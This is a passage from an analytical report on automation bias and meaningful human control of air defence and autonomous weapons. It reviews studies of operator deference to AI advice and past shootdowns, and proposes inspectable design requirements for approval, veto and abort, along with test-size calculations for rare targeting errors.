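In *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, Horowitz and Kahn (2023) tested 9,000 adults in nine countries. Each participant saw ten partly hidden aircraft and had seven or ten seconds to decide from the wings and tail whether each was friendly or hostile. In most rounds they then received advice, supposedly from an AI or a human analyst, and could change their answer. The advice was right or wrong at random.

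People with the least background in AI changed their answers after AI advice about 20 percent of the time, compared with 25 percent for people with a moderate background and 16 percent for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn think a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI. But a change of answer can also correct a mistake, so these rates measure deference rather than error. Participants also had good reason to take advice, since they got only 2.65 of five practice pictures right on average, barely better than guessing.

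Kahn, Horowitz and Samotin (2026), in *What is Human in Judgment?*, gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the US Army's academy, and compared them with 702 civilians of similar age and education from the earlier survey. They focused on the easier pictures, where a careful look could settle the answer. When the AI's advice was wrong, cadets switched to it an estimated 8 percent of the time and civilians 18 percent. The paper's headline rates of 3.9 and 9.0 percent are lower, apparently because they also count rounds in which the advice was right.

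The cadets did not necessarily catch the other 92 percent of the AI's mistakes, since some had probably given the same wrong answer before they saw the advice. They were also better at the task, getting 77 percent of the practice pictures right, compared with 52 percent for the civilians. The gap in following wrong advice remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but those scores were a rough measure of skill because they were based on only five pictures. Military training may have helped, but the experiment cannot separate its effect from that of the cadets' other advantages.

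Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct advice in about 45 percent of rounds, and conclude that people distrust good advice more often than they accept bad advice. The numbers don't support this well. If about half the advice was correct, the cadets' 229 "rejections" would make up nearly nine in ten of the rounds with correct advice. The cadets recognised most of the aircraft, so they could hardly have disagreed with correct advice that often. The count probably includes rounds in which a cadet's answer was already right and there was no reason to change it.

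People deferred much more in the experiment reported in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill* (Holbrook, Holman and colleagues, 2024). Participants saw eight images for 650 milliseconds each, half marked with an enemy symbol and half with an ally symbol. They then saw one of the images again without its symbol, and had to remember which symbol it had carried and decide whether to fire a missile. A humanoid robot gave its opinion, which was random, although participants did not know this.

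In the first of two experiments, 135 participants reversed their identifications 58 percent of the time when the robot disagreed. Their first answers were 72 percent accurate overall, but their final answers after a disagreement were 54 percent accurate. If their first answers were equally accurate in the rounds with disagreements, they gave up about 53 percent of their right answers and corrected about 72 percent of their wrong ones. That would mean they had some sense of when they were wrong, but still abandoned more right answers than wrong ones.

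"Overtrust" is a slightly harsh word for this. Participants were unsure of their own memories, and nobody told them whether their answers were right, so they could not learn that the robot's answers were guesses. The task resembles the position of an operator who has only a fading impression of the evidence and a machine that gives a definite answer, though Holbrook and colleagues say it was not a model of real targeting.

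### Telling people how reliable the aid is

One remedy is to tell the operator how often the machine is right. Wang, Jamieson and Hollands tested this in *Trust and Reliance on an Automated Combat Identification System* (2009) with a simulated rifle-mounted aid that queried a soldier's transponder and reported "unknown" if no reply came. The 24 participants used the aid at different levels of reliability, and the researchers told only half of them the level. Those who knew it adjusted their readiness to shoot more appropriately.

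Neyedli, Hollands and Jamieson (2011), in *Beyond Identity*, put the reliability information on the display so that users could follow changes during the task. People used this information better when the display combined it with the target's identity than when it showed it separately.

In a simulated surveillance task, *Automation Reliability and Dual-task Performance* found that some kinds of reliability information helped less than others, and it advises against directly showing the rates at which an aid detects real threats and correctly rejects harmless objects. An operator who sees a "hostile" label needs to know how often such labels are right. Where tanks are rare, software that detects 90 percent of them can still be wrong in nearly half of its tank reports, and an operator who sees only "90 percent" may trust those reports too much.

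People also react strongly to mistakes they see. Mary Dzindolet and colleagues, in *The Role of Trust in Automation Reliance* (2003), showed students slides of terrain at Fort Sill, an Army base, and asked whether each contained a camouflaged soldier. The students at first trusted an automated aid, but after seeing it make mistakes they distrusted it, even when it was reliable. Explaining why the aid might err restored their trust, even when that trust was unwarranted. A developer who explains a fault to a crew may therefore make them more comfortable with the machine without making them better at spotting the fault.

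The West Point cadets changed their answers almost twice as often when the researchers said that the adviser had "undergone extensive testing and training" as when they said testing was still under way. The description had no connection with whether the advice was right. Kahn and colleagues take the cadets' response as a sign of well-calibrated trust, but relying on test results is sensible only if the tests resemble the conditions of use, and an image recogniser's accuracy can collapse on new terrain.

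Experienced operators do not always adjust their use of automation to its reliability. In *The Relationship Between Trust, Control, and Automation Reliance in High-Demand Aviation Tasks*, Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2025) studied 17 US Army aviators who averaged almost 2,200 flight hours. The aviators managed four tasks at once and could hand any of them to automation that was either 70 or 90 percent reliable. They used it at similar rates at both levels, and their stated trust did not predict how much they used it. With so few people and trials of only five minutes, the experiment could have missed a modest difference. Even so, a force should not assume that pilots who say they are wary of a system will rely on it less.

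### Why attention fails

A supervisor has to find the machine's rare mistakes, and people are bad at finding rare things. In an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues (2005), people searching cluttered images for a tool missed 7 percent of the tools when half the images contained one, but 30 percent when only one image in 100 did.

Something similar happens when people watch a machine. In 1993 Raja Parasuraman, Robert Molloy and Indramani Singh had people do two flying tasks by hand while automation monitored the engine gauges. Participants caught about a third of the automation's failures when its reliability stayed constant, and about four-fifths when it alternated between high and low. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera that found the same pattern in other studies. People apparently see less reason to keep checking a machine when its reliability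 is constant.

A long watch makes this worse. After the shootdowns of 2003, Major General Vane asked how to keep a Patriot crew vigilant at the right moment when its work was "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley answers that people are very poor at staying vigilant and at keeping the broad awareness they need to intervene well. Devitt (2023), in *Meaningful Human Command*, adds that supervision can fail when a system is very fast or very slow. A missile defence system may act faster than anyone can follow, while an underwater drone may do so little for so long that its operator's mind wanders.

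Someone who only monitors knows less about the situation than someone doing the work. Mica Endsley and Esin Kiris (1995) gave people a navigation task with an expert system that later failed. People who had only watched the system make decisions understood the situation less well, and took longer to decide after it failed, than people who had made the decisions themselves.

A supervisor can need more time to get back into a task than a weapon allows. Alexander Eriksson and Neville Stanton (2017) asked drivers in a simulator to take over from an automated car when there was no emergency, which took them about two to 26 seconds. Drivers would probably be quicker in an emergency, but they would still lack the information they had missed. If a Patriot crew has ten seconds, a supervisor who spends eight of them working out what is happening has two left to judge whether the machine is right.

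Joachim Meyer, who studies how people respond to warnings, distinguishes between acting on an alarm and relying on silence. Frequent false alarms make people slower to act on the next alarm, while missed threats make them less willing to relax when the system is quiet. A crew that has seen ten friendly aircraft labelled hostile may therefore hesitate over a real missile. This hesitation doesn't show that the crew can tell correct labels from incorrect ones, because a crew that rejects every hostile label will catch all of the machine's false positives but also stop all of its correct engagements.

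Training may keep supervisors' distrust of one unreliable machine from spreading to others. PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms* describes an experiment in which experienced fighter pilots monitored four drones and chose one for a strike. One unreliable drone did not significantly reduce their trust in the others.

### What a second check is worth

Systems with a human in the loop can differ widely in how many mistakes they let through. If a machine labels 100 friendly aircraft hostile over a long war, a supervisor who independently catches 90 percent of these mistakes lets ten through, while one who catches 30 percent lets 70 through.

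The catch rate can fall from 90 to 30 percent without any change in the supervisor's skill. Suppose a supervisor catches 90 percent of wrong labels that he can check against separate evidence, such as a radio call or a camera, but only 10 percent of those for which he sees nothing except the machine's own display. If he has separate evidence for one label in four, he catches:

(0.25 × 90%) + (0.75 × 10%) = 30%

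The symbol, speed and heading on a supervisor's display can all be consistent with the machine's mistake because they come from the same faulty track. Checking them against each other may therefore not reveal the mistake.

Adding supervisors is a poor substitute for adding evidence. The table is based on three assumptions: all supervisors have separate evidence for the same quarter of the labels, any one of them can stop the launch, and supervisors looking at the same evidence still notice or miss a mistake independently of one another.

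| Arrangement | Wrong labels that get through, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| No supervisor | 100 |
| One supervisor, separate evidence for a quarter of labels | 70 |
| Two supervisors with the same evidence | 61 |
| Six supervisors with the same evidence | 40 |
| One supervisor, separate evidence for every label | 10 |

If two supervisors who each catch 30 percent of mistakes were independent, 49 of 100 mistakes would get through (100 × 0.7 × 0.7), not 61. The real number could be higher than 61 because people influence each other. A second operator who hears the first confirm the target may look less carefully. Similarly, reports from two Patriot batteries made a command centre more confident in a missile that did not exist.

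Supervisors may also catch a smaller share of the machine's mistakes as the machine improves. Suppose the machine makes 100 mistakes and the supervisor catches 80 percent of them, so 20 get through. If developers halve the mistakes to 50, and the supervisor, who now sees fewer of them, catches only 50 percent, 25 get through. The catch rate would have to stay above 60 percent for the better machine to make the whole arrangement safer. Developers should still make the machine more reliable, but a buyer can't assume that halving its errors will halve the number of wrong engagements.

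A supervisor can also make mistakes by stopping correct engagements. Suppose the machine labels 100 objects hostile and is right about 90 of them, and the supervisor stops 30 percent of the wrong engagements and 10 percent of the right ones. This prevents three wrong engagements but lets nine real threats go. In terms of the firing rule, that is worthwhile only if *F*, the harm from hitting something innocent, is more than three times *M*, the harm from sparing a hostile object. It would be worthwhile if the innocent object were an airliner and the threat were a slow drone with several defences still ahead of it, but not if the threat were a missile heading for a crowded base.

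### When people do improve the result

Policies that require human approval assume that people add good judgement. *Trust in the Machine* (Montgomery, 2019), a paper by a US Navy commander at the Naval War College, calls this assumption outdated because human judgement takes time that modern missiles no longer allow. It describes a fictional destroyer whose captain has set Aegis to wait for permission to fire. The crew has less than five seconds of warning, and missiles hit the ship. This scenario is not evidence about how often people err, but a supervisor can't help if the decision takes longer than the missile takes to arrive.

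People can do much better when they have time and something to check. In the experiments by Parasuraman and colleagues, participants caught nearly all of the automation's failures when watching the gauges was their only job. The cadets rarely switched their answers to match wrong advice when they could compare the aircraft with a guide. Horowitz and Kahn also looked at how participants who had done badly when practicing changed their answers. About half the changes made by those with little background in AI corrected a mistake rather than introducing one, compared with nearly 70 percent for those with the most.

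The best-known example from outside the laboratory is Stanislav Petrov, a Soviet officer who was on duty in September 1983 when a satellite system reported five American nuclear missiles. He reported it as a false alarm because he thought a real attack would involve many more missiles, he knew the system was new, and ground radar did not confirm the launch. He had a few minutes to think, and his reasons came from outside the system that raised the alarm. He later said he had not been certain, so his decision is better evidence that a person can catch such a mistake than that people usually will.

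People can also introduce errors when the machine's data are accurate. Kahn and colleagues cite the crew of the *Vincennes* as an example, but they overstate the case by writing that the ship's Aegis system had identified the airliner. Aegis had only recorded the plane's civilian transponder code and its climb.

In some tasks, the machine improves the person's results. In the aviators' experiment, each extra 10 percent of the time with automation on was associated with about one more point on the task score. The aviators did not report a lower workload, perhaps because they kept monitoring the automation.

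*The Effects of Degraded Vision and Automatic Combat Identification Reliability* (2003) reports a live-fire experiment at Virginia Tech in which 12 military police soldiers wore goggles that dimmed their sight and fired rifles fitted with an identification aid that was 100 or 60 percent reliable. The aid's reliability significantly affected how many friendly targets they shot, and the size of the effect depended on how well they could see. The soldiers' judgement evidently did not make up for the aid's mistakes. Neither reliability nor vision significantly affected how many enemy targets they missed, although 12 people are too few to rule out an effect.

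These results support human supervision when decisions are slow and the supervisor has separate evidence and few other duties. They provide little support for it as a general safeguard, and almost none when a busy person has only seconds to approve what is on a screen.

### From the laboratory to a crew in combat

These findings are probably a better guide to the direction of the effect in military crews than to its size. Some of the experiments likely exaggerate the problem, because many participants could barely do the task unaided, had no colleagues to consult, and had little at stake. The cadets, for example, received 0.1 percent of their course marks for taking part. A trained operator, by contrast, knows what a normal track looks like and may have seen the machine fail before.

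Training also changes how people read a situation. *Leading the Convoy* found that military and civilian participants perceived the same simulated decision differently and made different choices. This is a reason not to apply students' error rates to soldiers, but it doesn't show that soldiers would make fewer errors. Patriot crews in 2003 had more training than any student volunteer, and part of that training had taught them to trust the system.

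Other features of the experiments make supervision look easier than it is. About half the advice in the aircraft and drone tasks was wrong, so participants had far more chances to become suspicious than most crews would. If supervisors miss more mistakes as mistakes become rarer, laboratory results overstate the share they would catch in a war like the one with Iran in 2026, in which very few engagements were wrong. Volunteers are also rested and not under fire.

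The research is also limited by its age. CSET's *Trusted Partners* notes that most studies of trust concern older automation and expert systems, and that far fewer deal with AI. Older alarms tended to fail in a few ways that a crew could learn. A trained network may fail on one kind of terrain and work well on the next, so knowing its past mistakes may help a crew less.

Workload may matter more than any of these differences. The Army aviators were more likely to accept a prompt to use automation when their workload was high, and AI lets fewer people handle more targets. According to Kahn and colleagues, an American corps using the Maven Smart System, which helps staff find and process targets, had about 20 people matching the performance of a 2003 targeting cell of more than 2,000. Not all of those 2,000 were checking identities. But if 20 people process as many targets as 2,000 did, each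 person has far less time to question each target, and fewer colleagues who might know something not on the screen.

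## Designing approval, veto and abort

A supervisor can stop a wrong engagement by refusing to approve a shot, by vetoing a shot that the system would otherwise fire, or by aborting a missile in flight. How well these safeguards work depends largely on the defaults, delays and displays that designers choose.

### What happens if nobody acts

Every weapon needs a rule for when its operator neither approves nor vetoes. Without input, Patriot's semi-automatic mode holds fire, which may let a missile through, while its automatic mode fires, which may destroy a friendly jet.

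A system that holds fire by default won't launch if the operator is absent, but it will if the operator approves a launch by mistake. The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado had this default and approved the launch. The F/A-18 was shot down under the opposite default, in which the system fires unless an operator vetoes the launch. An order to ready the launchers caused the system to fire. CNA reports that it fired a few seconds after the order, which left almost no time for a veto.

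A system that fires by default has to give the operator time to veto the shot. Designers could make it wait to fire until the last moment at which a shot would still work. This gives the operator as much time as possible, but it can leave the defenders no time for a second shot.

Firing by default is most dangerous when the weapon also treats a missing IFF reply as hostile. According to a press account cited in *Meaning-less Human Control*, by Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts, the Russian-made Tor-M1 in automatic mode targets every object that its IFF does not recognise as friendly. It would then fire at an airliner that sends no military code if the operator did nothing. A weapon that fires by default should therefore start from weapons tight.

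### Which targets need approval

Requiring approval to fire at aircraft but not at missiles would not have protected the two friendly aircraft that Patriot shot down in 2003, because its computer had labelled both as missiles. This compromise is appealing because missiles leave less time for approval and mistakes about aircraft kill more people.

It would be safer to require approval whenever the object could plausibly be a crewed aircraft, whatever its label. The Tornado was descending towards a friendly airfield at a published speed and height, which should have been enough to require approval. The false track that led to the F/A-18's loss moved like a ballistic missile, so it would have needed a further test, such as confirmation by a different kind of sensor.

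Developers have a good reason for defining missiles broadly. Bode and Watts point out that a narrow definition can miss a missile that flies a little slower than expected or comes from an unusual angle. A system could use the broad definition to alert the crew and a much narrower one for automatic fire. Firing at anything that met only the broad definition would need approval.

Some weapons already restrict their own targets without human supervision. *A Human-Centric Framework* (Deveraux, 2026), a US Army War College monograph, describes the Mark 60 CAPTOR, a Cold War mine that lay on the seabed and launched a torpedo when it detected a submarine. Its designers set it to ignore surface ships. This protected merchant crews, but restricting targets by class cannot protect a friendly submarine from a weapon that targets submarines.

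CNA suggests introducing autonomous weapons first in settings where targets are easier to tell apart, including air defence, where it considers civilians rare or easy to identify. The record gives little support for including air defence. Air defences shot down three airliners, in 1988, 2014 and 2020, killing all 764 people aboard.

### How much time a person has

Bode and Watts compiled a catalogue of 28 air defence systems from public sources. Several short-range ones, including the Crotale and the Pantsir-S1, reportedly take about six seconds from detecting a target to engaging it in automatic mode. These figures describe how fast the machine can act. How long a person has to decide also depends on the target's speed and how far away the radar first detects it:

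time to decide = (*D* − *L*) / *v* − delays

Here *D* is the distance at detection, *v* is the target's speed, and *L* is the target's distance at the last useful moment to launch. If the interceptor flies at speed *u* and must hit the target at least a distance *K* away, then *L* = *K* × (1 + *v*/*u*), because the target keeps approaching while the interceptor flies.

The table works this out with invented numbers for a short-range missile and a slow drone, both flying straight at the battery. The interceptor flies at 1,000 metres per second and has to hit its target at least 4 kilometres away.

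| | Short-range missile | Slow drone |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 500 m/s | 50 m/s |
| Distance at detection | 16 km | 10 km |
| Distance at last useful launch | 6 km | 4.2 km |
| Time between the two | 20 s | 116 s |
| Tracking and classification | −6 s | −6 s |
| Display and launcher delays | −2 s | −2 s |
| Left for an operator at the battery | 12 s | 108 s |
| Radio call to headquarters and reply | −15 s | −15 s |
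| Left for a decision at headquarters | None | 93 s |

Suppose an operator needs five seconds to notice an alert and read the track, three to repeat the IFF query, 15 to point a camera and look, and 30 to ask an air controller. Against the drone, the operator can complete all four steps in 53 seconds with 55 to spare, so the veto is real. Against the missile, the operator has only four seconds left after reading the track and repeating the query. The veto is then nominal, unless the operator already knows, for example, that a friendly jet is due on that bearing.

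After the second shootdown of 2003, every Patriot launch required outside approval. This was a problem because headquarters cannot approve a shot at an incoming missile in time.

An operator may have too little time to veto even when the target is slow. If a hill hides the drone until it is 5 kilometres away, the operator has eight seconds, less than for the missile. A requirement should therefore specify how many seconds the operator has to veto, rather than types of target, and the display should count down to the last moment when a launch would still be useful.

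Taking longer to decide also leaves less time for a second shot. If the battery fires as soon as its machinery is ready, eight seconds after detection, the interceptor meets the missile 8 kilometres away. That leaves time for a second shot, allowing two seconds to notice a miss and launch again. The operator can spend three seconds deciding and still have time for both shots, or spend 12 and have time for only one. If each interceptor independently has a 70 percent chance of hitting, those nine extra seconds lower the chance of stopping the missile from 91 to 70 percent. The crew could fire two interceptors together at the end, but would then use two even when one would have been enough.

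### What the display shows

More time does not help an operator who lacks the information to check a target. In 2014, a Buk missile shot down Malaysia Airlines Flight 17 over eastern Ukraine with 298 people aboard. The launch vehicle was apparently operating without the command vehicle and large search radar that normally accompany it. One expert quoted by Bode and Watts thought its crew would have known little more than that something was flying at 33,000 feet. It is uncertain how automatic the engagement was, but a veto would have been of little use to a crew with so few details about the target.

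A camera can supply evidence independent of the radar. The maker of the Crotale says the system's infrared camera lets operators tell a dangerous aircraft from a toy drone, and even a Finnish aircraft from a Russian one. That is a sales claim, and cloud or distance can obscure the target. But even a blurred picture could show an operator that a supposed missile has wings.

Information from another person can be wrong too. Near Basra on 28 March 2003, two American A-10 pilots saw orange objects on a convoy and wondered whether they were the panels that mark friendly vehicles. They asked their controller, who said there were no friendly forces nearby. According to CNA, the pilots then decided the objects were rockets and attacked. They killed one British soldier and wounded four.

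The pilots had noticed the right clue and asked a sensible question, but the controller's answer led them to explain the clue away. A display that merged all the evidence into one "hostile" label would automatically hide such a conflicting clue. The display should instead keep the clue visible next to the controller's report and show how old the information behind that report is.

Showing everything can also overload a crew. Analysts have doubted whether even the best-trained crew could handle the volume of Aegis data while under stress. The main screen should show the one or two strongest reasons not to fire, with their source and age, and a single button should bring up the rest. If the only evidence comes from the track itself, the screen should show that too.

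### Who else can stop a shot

The person with the best reason not to fire may be far from the weapon. In February 2010, a Predator drone followed vehicles in Uruzgan province, Afghanistan, for about three and a half hours while American forces on the ground considered whether they were a threat. Analysts watching the video from another location told the drone's crew that children were present. The crew did not pass this on, and the analysts had no direct link to the ground force. Helicopters attacked, causing 23 civilian casualties, according to CNA.

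Those three and a half hours were far longer than any air defence crew gets. The analysts needed a way to reach the person making the decision, or to stop the attack themselves. The helicopter pilots could stop it, but did so only after they had fired, when they saw people in brightly coloured clothes, which suggested that some were women.

Stopping an attack late can still save lives. Near Nasiriyah on 23 March 2003, an A-10 pilot who had been told that there were no friendly forces north of a bridge made at least eight attacks on US Marines there. About 20 minutes passed before anyone realised the mistake and halted the attacks. At least ten Marines died. In *The End of the Loop*, US Army lawyer DiNapoli (2026) similarly argues that a person supervising a drone swarm may be unable to prevent the first wrong attack but can stop the rest.

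When many people have a veto, one of them may be wrong, and an enemy who gets onto the radio could protect a real missile by claiming that it is friendly. A veto also does little good if nobody acts on the call, as happened aboard the *Gettysburg*.

A reasonable compromise is to let a few designated people, such as the air controller, the carrier's landing officer and the crews of neighbouring batteries, place a temporary hold on a single track. The hold would stop the launch without waiting for someone to answer a radio. It would expire unless the commander extended it, and the commander could also overrule it. Against the missile in the table, even a ten-second hold could use up most of the available time, so the system would have to show the person placing it how long the battery could safely wait.

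### Aborting a missile in flight

An abort lets a crew fire early and keep checking while the weapon is in flight, but the extra time is short. In the example above, an interceptor flies for eight seconds if it is launched at the missile as soon as possible, and for four if it is launched at the last useful moment. The first missile from the *Vincennes* took 21 seconds to reach Flight 655.

The Army's inquiry into the F/A-18 shootdown found that there had been enough evidence to terminate the engagement after launch. It recommended a reprimand from a general for the tactical director who had ordered the launchers to ready. Hawley thinks this was hindsight. The crew believed they had fired at a ballistic missile, and he doubts they ever knew for certain that they had hit a jet.

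The interceptor's seeker found an aircraft instead of a missile, and that evidence could arguably have saved the F/A-18. If a seeker can distinguish the two, the interceptor could disarm itself, without a person having to react, when what it finds does not match what the battery fired at. But a seeker that is too strict would abort good shots, because a tumbling or damaged missile can look odd.

An abort command is worth having as a last resort, but it has weaknesses. An enemy may try to jam or imitate it, and many missiles have no link to receive it. A crew may also fire more readily if they believe they can change their minds. Designers should not count the few seconds in which an abort is possible as time to decide whether to fire.

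### When a link or an identity source fails

If an autonomous weapon loses contact with its operator, it can stop, carry on with a target that a person has already approved, or keep looking for new targets. Deveraux describes a strict US policy under which a system that cannot complete its mission within its set limits, and cannot get new guidance, has to return to base or destroy itself. He notes that this burdens units whose communications are being jammed, which are often the units that most want autonomous weapons.

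Jamming disarms weapons that stop when the link to the operator fails, and it removes the human veto over weapons that carry on. Accidental interference from friendly equipment also removes that veto. A sensible middle course is to let a weapon already close to an approved target continue its attack, but the approval should lapse after a short time, because a vehicle that was alone when the operator approved the strike may be parked beside a school 20 minutes later.

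When a battery with a crew loses contact, the crew can make decisions locally, but it may know less. The battery that shot down the Tornado was missing its communications equipment, and the Iranian operator who fired at Flight 752 had failed to reach his superiors. Losing contact should therefore never give a crew or a machine wider permission to fire than it had before. The crew could still be allowed to fire in self-defense at a narrow set of clearly identified missiles, but would hold fire on everything else.

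The same principle applies when IFF or a data link fails and the tracks that relied on it go back to "unknown". If that leaves the crew unable to identify anything, the commander has to decide whether to clear friendly aircraft out of the area or accept more risk to the ship.

### Attacks too large to approve shot by shot

Requiring approval for each shot can lead to the deaths of the people it is meant to protect. If 20 of the missiles in the table arrive together, an operator who spends eight seconds on each can approve only one shot in the 12 seconds available, and the other 19 missiles go unopposed. Ten drones arriving together leave about 11 seconds for each, so even slow targets can leave an operator too little time for a meaningful veto if there are enough of them.

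Hawley criticizes Patriot but accepts that a large ballistic missile attack calls for near-autonomous operation. Operators who supervised too closely could be overwhelmed, or could restrict the system when it had to operate freely. The mistake in 2003 was to prepare crews for such an attack and keep them operating that way when Iraq was firing missiles a few at a time.

Deveraux imagines small armed drones forming a protective bubble around a unit. An operator supervises them on a tablet, but the commander can end the supervision if the unit comes under attack or is about to be overrun. This frees the operator to fight, and Deveraux argues that such emergencies justify acting on less certainty. The firing rule partly supports this argument, because sparing a real threat would then do great harm.

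But emergencies are also when crews make mistaken shootdowns. All the shootdowns that Bode and Watts examined happened when forces were on high alert, and the crew of the *Gettysburg* fired during a drone and missile attack. Dropping supervision whenever an attack begins would remove it when friendly aircraft are most likely to be off their planned routes. In Deveraux's example, many mistakes would destroy only another drone, but he accepts that the swarm might have trouble recognising friendly aircraft. Automatic permission in that case should exclude anything large enough to carry a person.

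A commander can approve automatic fire against a whole attack while limiting it by target type, direction and time. For example, one order could allow automatic fire at ballistic missile tracks coming from the north for the next five minutes, once friendly aircraft have left that sector. The system would then go back to holding fire. It could be disastrous if the order expired during an attack, so the display should warn the commander beforehand and let them renew it with one action. Someone would still have to decide every few minutes whether the emergency was continuing.

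### Where control belongs

Researchers disagree about whether a person must be able to control each attack or whether earlier control can be enough. Larry Lewis of CNA argues that focusing on the trigger pull misses most chances to prevent a mistake, and that people often get that final decision wrong. Before a Patriot battery shot down the F/A-18, for example, planners had put Patriot batteries in the Karbala Gap without setting up return corridors for aircraft. The crew of the early-warning aircraft had not worked with the batteries to build a shared picture. Patriot operators had not compared their tracks with other information, and nobody reported the engagement to a higher headquarters that might have known more. Lewis wants governments to judge weapons by how many mistaken attacks occur and to treat human control as one way to reduce them.

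Bode and Watts argue that control at the moment of use is decisive. They call it "meaningless" in air defence because operators have too little time and understanding to deliberate, and because their role has shrunk as machines have taken over more tasks. They fear that armed forces now treat such limited control as normal. In their view, an operator needs to understand how the system selects targets and where it fails, know enough about the surrounding situation, and be able both to question the machine's output and to abort. They want international law to make these conditions a limit on autonomous weapons.

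Hawley describes a "dangerous middle ground" in which automation is too unreliable to leave alone, but people cannot supervise it reliably. He would still use such systems, but only with crews who have learned from difficult cases when to distrust them.

Deveraux would rely mainly on limits set before launch. Trained staff would choose the area, the duration and the permitted targets, and a commander with the proper authority would be accountable for the result. Deveraux draws on Robert Work, a former US deputy defence secretary, who holds that a weapon meets the standard of human judgement if its actions follow from a deliberate human decision to carry out a lawful attack. On this view, a human is always in the loop because people design the weapon and decide where to send it.

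DiNapoli takes a position between these. He would drop the phrases "in the loop" and "on the loop", because which one applies depends on where one draws the loop. A driver using adaptive cruise control is in the loop if the task is driving the car, and on it if the task is keeping a safe distance. DiNapoli keeps the idea of meaningful human control, but says that people can exercise it through design and testing, operation, or oversight. Less of one requires more of another, in his view. His example is C-RAM, a gun system that shoots down rockets and mortar rounds. Even when it fires by itself, it applies rules that engineers worked out in advance. He notes that the International Committee of the Red Cross is unsure whether such earlier control can make up for little or no control when the weapon selects and attacks a target.

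The two sides agree on more of the facts than their conclusions suggest. Deveraux concedes that automation bias and the speed required may make supervision of defensive systems less meaningful than advertised, which is close to what Bode and Watts say. He concludes that the important control has to come earlier, while they conclude that governments should not accept the loss of control at the moment of use.

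The incidents support Lewis's claim that earlier decisions matter. A human approved the launch that hit the Tornado, and narrower missile criteria would have prevented it. But an earlier decision can be out of date by the time the weapon fires. Someone testing a classifier in a laboratory cannot know that a jet will return by a different route. DiNapoli's trade-off therefore works only when the added control addresses the same kind of mistake as the control it replaces.

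Bode and Watts show convincingly that a human at the console can have almost no influence. But they studied systems that had shot down the wrong aircraft, so their cases cannot show how often operators stop a mistake. Their claim that software updates gradually reduced human control is also weaker for Patriot, which had an automatic mode from the start, and the Army changed how crews used it in 1991. Their recommendations also do not explain how a ship should defend itself against a missile that arrives too fast for an operator to meet the conditions they set.

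There is little evidence for relying on limits set before launch. The US Navy's Tomahawk anti-ship missile of the 1980s could search for a ship on its own, but the Navy never fired it at an enemy. The Air Force and Army developed the Low Cost Autonomous Attack Submunition, a small munition that would hunt for vehicles, but never fielded it. According to Work, defence leaders thought the risk of hitting the wrong target was too high, especially as the search area and flight time grew. Limits on area and time are therefore sensible, but there is little combat experience to show how tight they need to be.

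The time available settles part of the dispute. When a crew has 12 seconds, most useful control has to come earlier, through cleared airspace, narrow criteria and limited permission to fire. When it has 100 seconds and separate evidence, it has no good reason to give up control at the moment of use. The hard cases are weapons that search for targets for hours beyond radio range, where nobody can supervise them and conditions may change after launch. Deveraux would allow some of them, but Bode and Watts would not.

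### Requirements an inspector can check

"Appropriate human judgement" is hard to inspect. The requirements below are narrower, and an inspector could check each one on the equipment itself.

| Requirement | What the inspector does |
|---|---|
| Every connected display shows whether silence means fire or hold for each class of target | Changes the setting at one station and reads the displays at all the others, including headquarters |
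| No command that prepares equipment can release a shot | Readies the launchers in every mode with a simulated target present, and confirms that nothing fires |
| Any track that could be a crewed aircraft needs approval, whatever its label | Replays recorded flights of friendly jets and airliners, including steep descents without an IFF reply |
| The display counts down to the last useful launch, and a veto counts as a safeguard only if the crew can finish a named set of checks in time | Compares the countdown with how long ordinary crews take, including late detections and several targets at once |
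| The display shows evidence from outside the track, or states that there is none | Traces each item on the screen back to the sensor or person it came from |
| Named people outside the crew can hold fire on one track with a single action | Measures the delay while the radio circuits are busy |
| The crew knows the last moment at which an abort works | Measures the time from pressing the button to the missile's response |
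| Losing a link never adds targets or changes the default from hold to fire | Disconnects each link in turn, then several together |
| When an identity source fails, tracks that relied on it return to "unknown" | Switches off the source without telling the crew |
| Permission for automatic fire always has a sector, a target class and an expiry time | Tries to enter an order with one of these missing |

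A weapon that fails the time test may still be worth buying, for instance to defend a ship against fast missiles. But the buyer should then assume that operators cannot veto its attacks on those targets, and require the machine to meet the limit on wrong engagements on its own.

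## Testing the system and deciding where it may be used

When operators have no time to veto a weapon's attacks, the buyer needs to know its error rate before fielding it. Errors rare enough to tolerate are also too rare to appear in most test programmes, so a test without errors can be weak evidence that the rate is acceptable.

### How many trials a rare error needs

Suppose a weapon has the same small probability *p* of wrongly engaging each friendly flight it sees, and the flights are independent. The chance that it makes no mistake in *n* flights is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. After a clean test, testers can work out how high *p* would have to be for the result to be a 5 percent fluke:

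(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ 3/*n* when *p* is small

The 3 is the natural logarithm of 20, rounded. By this rule, 300 flights without an error put the 95 percent upper bound on the error rate at one in 100. This means that a weapon with a higher error rate would make at least one mistake in at least 95 percent of such tests, not that there is a 95 percent chance that the true rate is below one in 100.

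A limit of one wrong engagement in 450,000 flights would have kept errors to 1 percent of Patriot engagements in 2003. Demonstrating that a system meets this limit takes 1.35 million flights without a wrong engagement, as many flights as in 33 wars the size of the one in 2003. A test range with 20 flights a day would need 185 years.

Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation did the same calculation for self-driving cars in 2016. To show that the cars were no deadlier per mile than American drivers, developers would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles an hour would take about 12.5 years to cover that distance.

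If the weapon makes a mistake during the test, the testers need more flights to support the same claim:

| Claimed error rate | Flights needed with no errors | With one error | With two errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| One in 100 | 300 | 470 | 630 |
| One in 20,500 (the 2003 record) | 61,500 | 97,000 | 129,000 |
| One in 450,000 | 1.35 million | 2.13 million | 2.83 million |

The buyer has to fix the number of flights and permitted errors in advance. If the supplier can keep adding flights until the figures look good, a bad weapon will sometimes pass by luck. A good weapon can also fail by chance. One that exactly meets the limit of one error in 450,000 flights has only a 5 percent chance of completing 1.35 million flights without an error. To have a 90 percent chance, it would need an error rate of about one in 13 million.

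A weapon that never fired would pass all these tests, so testers also have to include hostile targets. Testing with hostile targets takes far fewer trials because buyers can usually accept more misses. Engaging 59 out of 59 is enough to claim that the weapon engages at least 95 percent of hostile targets.

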